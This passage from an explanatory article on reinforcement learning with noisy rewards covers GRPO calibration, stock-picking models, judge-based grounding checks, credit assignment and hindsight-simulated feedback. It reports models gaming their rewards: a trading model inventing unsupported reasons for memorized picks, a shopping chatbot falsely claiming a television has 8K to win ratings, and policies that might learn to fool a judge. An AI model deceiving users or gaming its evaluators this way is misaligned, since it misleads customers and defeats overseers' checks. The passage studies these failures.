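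Subtracting the average of a group of G attempts is harmless because it only multiplies the average estimate by (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the problem, because the standard deviation depends on how the event turned out.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and a group contains two forecasts, 70 percent and 80 percent. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. As with the Brier score, forecasting the true probability earns the best average score. The table shows the estimated advantage of the 80 percent forecast, the worse of the two.

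| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.014 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the occasional large penalty rightly outweighs the frequent small gain. The division makes both the same size, so the algorithm favours the forecast that wins more often, regardless of how much is gained or lost each time. The effect is milder in larger groups, but it reinforces itself. As the forecasts move above 50 percent, their rewards spread out more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks that penalty further.

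Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
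| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO learned to forecast the lowest available probability, 1 percent, for every category whose chance was below 50 percent, and the highest, 99 percent, for every category above it. Accuracy barely changed, because it depends only on which side of 50 percent a forecast falls. A developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the model assigns 99 percent to an event with a 55 percent chance.

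For the gene experiments, they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene's activity would strongly affect a group of other genes. They kept training the GRPO model after its validation score had begun to fall, to see where it would end up. A developer who stopped earlier would probably get a less overconfident model. Afifi and colleagues' forecaster became better calibrated after a single pass of GRPO through its questions, so a short run of GRPO does not always ruin calibration.

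The same division could hide a rare loss even when the training data contains it. Suppose one portfolio beats another by 1 point on 99 days out of 100 and trails it by 200 points on the other day. With only these two in each group, the first portfolio's average advantage is −0.5 before the division and +0.98 after it. Sun and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both divide by the group's standard deviation when they train their trading models. Subtracting the average already removes market trends, which Sun and colleagues give as their reason for dividing.

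### One year of market history

Unbiased estimates average out luck only over independent outcomes. Sun and colleagues trained their stock-picking model on Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. They paired each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends, and the model made eight attempts at each pairing. With roughly 240 trading days in the year, each pass through the data gives almost 29,000 rewards. But each reward covers the next ten trading days, so the year contains only about 24 periods that do not overlap.

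Forecasting models can have the same limit. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses each event's outcome to train decisions made at several earlier dates. This gives the model practice with different amounts of evidence, but a single upset will penalize sound forecasts from all those dates at once.

Sun and colleagues tested their models on the next four months, July to October 2025. They also had a judge model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the news supported each model's reasoning and choices. The reward for the "checked" model in the table combined returns with this rating. Figures in brackets are standard deviations over five training runs.

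| Model | Gain in China | Grounding score in China | Gain in the US | Grounding score in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% (2.6) | 0.90 | 16.9% (4.0) | 0.77 |
| Trained on returns only | 37.6% (1.8) | 0.44 | 12.6% (1.2) | 0.66 |
| Checked | 37.8% (1.7) | 0.97 | 15.3% (4.3) | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone raised profits in the home market, but the share of unsupported claims in the model's stated reasons rose from 2 to 23 percent. Sun and colleagues think the model memorized stocks that had risen during training and invented reasons to buy them. The result fits that explanation, since such a habit would make money in the next four months if the same stocks kept rising, but would be useless in the US.

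#### Checking the reasoning

The check has two stages. A search first finds the passages about the chosen stocks that bear most closely on the model's answer. The judge model then scores whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the passages. The average of the three scores, s, changes the reward for a return of r:

- r × (0.5 + s) after a gain
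- r × (2 − s) after a loss

A gain of 4 points therefore becomes a reward of 6 with perfect grounding and 2 with none, while a loss of 4 becomes a penalty of 4 with perfect grounding and 8 with none. Sun and colleagues also tried multiplying r by s, but that rule favors poor reasoning after a loss, because a score of zero cancels the penalty. The model trained with it averaged 0.71 for grounding on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones.

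The two-part rule, however, can favour gambles. A well-argued gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose 4 points earns a reward of 6 or −4, an average of +1, although its expected gain is zero. The reward is convex, like the fees that encourage fund managers to take risks. In China, the checked model did have a slightly larger maximum loss from a peak than the model trained on returns alone, 12.0 percent against 10.9. But a version that added 2 × s to the return, which does not favour gambles, had almost the same maximum loss, so the convex reward may not be the cause.

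The check clearly restored grounded reasoning in the home market, but the model had been trained to raise this same score, so an independent review would be stronger evidence. The check did not demonstrably improve the model's judgment. On US stocks, the checked model earned 1.6 points less than the untrained one, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. That variation also understates the uncertainty, because all the runs faced the same four months. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method across full market cycles, and that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge.

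### Good actions that rarely occur

An algorithm cannot reinforce an action that the policy never takes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a good action has to succeed before training picks it up. They built a puzzle in which a model must open a chest. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed attempt looks the same whether the key jammed by chance or the lock has changed.

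Suppose locks change in 5 percent of games. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the lock has changed is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if that chance is above 44 percent. A good player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on games by a player who switched with a probability equal to this changing belief. The models learned to do the same, and reinforcement learning on wins then improved their choices, cutting the share that went to the hammer after one failure from 22 to 10 percent and raising the share after two failures from 56 to 77 percent. No single game shows whether a failure was bad luck, but the models learned from many games how much one failure should count. In Nakayashiki's experiment, by contrast, agents sometimes abandoned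 the better tool because of a lesson from a single chance failure.

When the training games rarely showed the switch, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, because using the key still won most games. Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch for either all nine kinds of obstacle or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

What predicted success was the number of groups of attempts in which the switch would win at least once, calculated before training. If one attempt makes a winning switch with probability q, a group of N attempts contains one with probability

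1 − (1 − q)^N

The expected number of successful groups in a run is the sum of each group's chance of success. A run had about a one in ten chance of learning when this number was 10, an even chance when it was about 35, and a nine in ten chance when it was 80. A second successful attempt in the same group adds little, so many small groups work better than a few large ones. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but one of ten did with groups of 256.

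Repeating problems can also help. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one out of ten to all ten. Repetition gives the policy more chances to find the rare action. It would not help the stock-picking model, because the price history is the same each time a day is repeated.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues stress that the figure of 35 is specific to their puzzle and training recipe. For instance, dividing by the group's standard deviation raised the number needed by about half. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters, and they could not yet run the test on a large pre-trained model. The result is still a reason to be cautious about single runs, since two runs with identical settings can end at opposite extremes.

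### Separating an action's effect from chance

A long task involves many actions but may end in one success or failure. If an agent makes 30 good decisions and then a server crash causes the task to fail, a reward based only on the final result penalizes all 30. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the result.

One approach uses a critic that estimates the chance of success at each step. Suppose the agent has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task. It picks a good tool, which raises the chance to 70 percent, and then an unrelated outage makes the task fail. The critic's estimate rose by 20 points after the choice of tool and fell by 70 after the outage. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, calculate an action's credit from such changes:

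credit = change after this step + λ × next change + λ² × the one after that + …

The choice of tool receives +0.2 with λ = 0, −0.15 with λ = 0.5, and −0.5 with λ = 1, which counts the outage in full. A low λ removes more of the effect of later luck but relies more on the critic being right. Even with λ = 0, the change includes the environment's immediate response, so choosing a good tool is still penalized if the tool happens to fail at once.

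Critics are often not good enough for this. Liu and colleagues tested critics trained with PPO by returning to the same point in a task, trying several actions, and continuing the task several times after each one. For decisions far from the end of the task, the critics ranked the actions little better than chance. The researchers therefore trained a critic to predict success directly, and gave less weight to the credit it assigned when its predictions were poor. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the other methods they tried, across five sets of agent tasks.

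Their test is a counterfactual method, since it compares what happens after different actions from the same starting point. Developers can use such replays to assign credit during training, but this takes many extra attempts. Replays also require a task that can restart from exactly the same state, which is possible in a software environment but not when a hospital treats a patient.

Another counterfactual method takes less computation and puts information about luck into the baseline. The earlier proof that a baseline does no harm still holds for information that arrives after the decision, provided the action could not have affected it. If a storm delays every route a delivery agent could have chosen by 40 minutes, subtracting those 40 minutes gives a clearer measure of the choice. But if the agent's vans caused a traffic jam, subtracting that delay would hide a real effect of the agent's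 decision.

Hindsight methods instead compare how often the policy takes an action overall with how often it took that action in successful attempts. If the policy chooses bet A half the time, A will account for 73 percent of its wins, which shows that A helps. An irrelevant choice, such as which of two identical tables to sit at, will account for the same share of wins as of all attempts, so it receives no credit. These shares come from many attempts, so the method does not rely on a single win. It does not account for the size of gains and losses unless the developer includes them.

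### Feedback after simulated consequences

Despite the risk of outcome bias, showing consequences to the evaluators who provide feedback can help. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it did. Many chatbots learn from ratings that people give at the end of a conversation. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claims that one in the shop has it. The shopper gives a good rating and discovers the truth only at home. Learning from such ratings teaches the chatbot to raise expectations instead of giving good advice.

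The researchers trained models as shopping assistants, using a larger language model to play the customers. When the customers rated the conversation immediately, training raised their satisfaction but made their purchases worse. In the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customers gave a rating only after the larger model had simulated the purchase and what they would find out about it.

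The researchers tested the two kinds of assistant with 200 people. Participants scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked what they needed. For a suitable product, they scored the lowest available price divided by the price they paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
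| Satisfaction after learning the result, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

This does not conflict with the experiments on outcome bias, in which raters already knew the relevant facts. Here, the chatbot could see the product's features and the customer could not. Learning that the television lacks 8K resolution shows that the advice was false when the chatbot gave it. The chatbot also cannot change the simulated result by sounding confident, as long as the simulator uses the product's actual features and not the conversation.

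Liang and colleagues did not test advice whose results depend mainly on luck. If a chatbot recommended an investment and the evaluator saw one simulated year, the evaluator might reward a lucky gain. In simulation, unlike in real life, the developer can address this by showing the evaluator the average of 1,000 simulated years, or the whole range of results. Liang and colleagues' formal definition averages over possible futures, so it is an ex ante measure if the simulator's probabilities are sound.

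### Process rewards under noise

When results are noisy, a developer can instead reward the reasoning or steps behind a decision. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) argues for doing this in forecasting with a rubric, a written list of criteria, which can provide feedback before the event happens. But it notes that earlier work leaves open how to design criteria for forecasting and how to assign credit over a long investigation.

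A process reward is usually less noisy than an outcome reward, but its errors may be systematic. Suppose a judge model always overrates a polished plan by 5 points compared with a plain one, and luck makes each plan's results vary with a standard deviation of 50 points. After 200 independent results for each plan, the standard error of the difference between their averages is also 5 points. Until then, the judge's rating is typically closer to the truth than the averages are. After that, the averages are typically closer, because more results keep reducing their error but don't reduce the judge's.

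Training can also make the judge's error grow. A policy rewarded for polish will produce more of it, so a judge that was initially off by 5 points may later be off by much more. The developer should keep checking the process score against fresh outcomes or against evaluators not involved in training. Combining the two rewards does not automatically avoid the problem, as the well-argued gamble in the stock-picking example shows.

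### When outcome rewards are enough

An outcome reward can teach good judgment without a process check if four conditions hold:

- The reward counts the size of gains and losses, including harm that appears later.
- The algorithm's estimate of the gradient is right on average, or close to it.
- Training includes many independent outcomes for each kind of decision, with rare large losses among them.
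- The policy already takes good actions often enough for some of them to succeed.

A poker program that plays against itself can meet all of these conditions, because a computer can deal millions of fresh hands. A delivery planner trained in a simulator can too, if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

Stock picking usually fails the third condition. Suppose one style of investing beats another by an average of 0.3 points per ten-day period, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average difference will reach twice its standard error after 400 independent periods, or about 16 years of trading, but a year of training data contains only about 24 periods.
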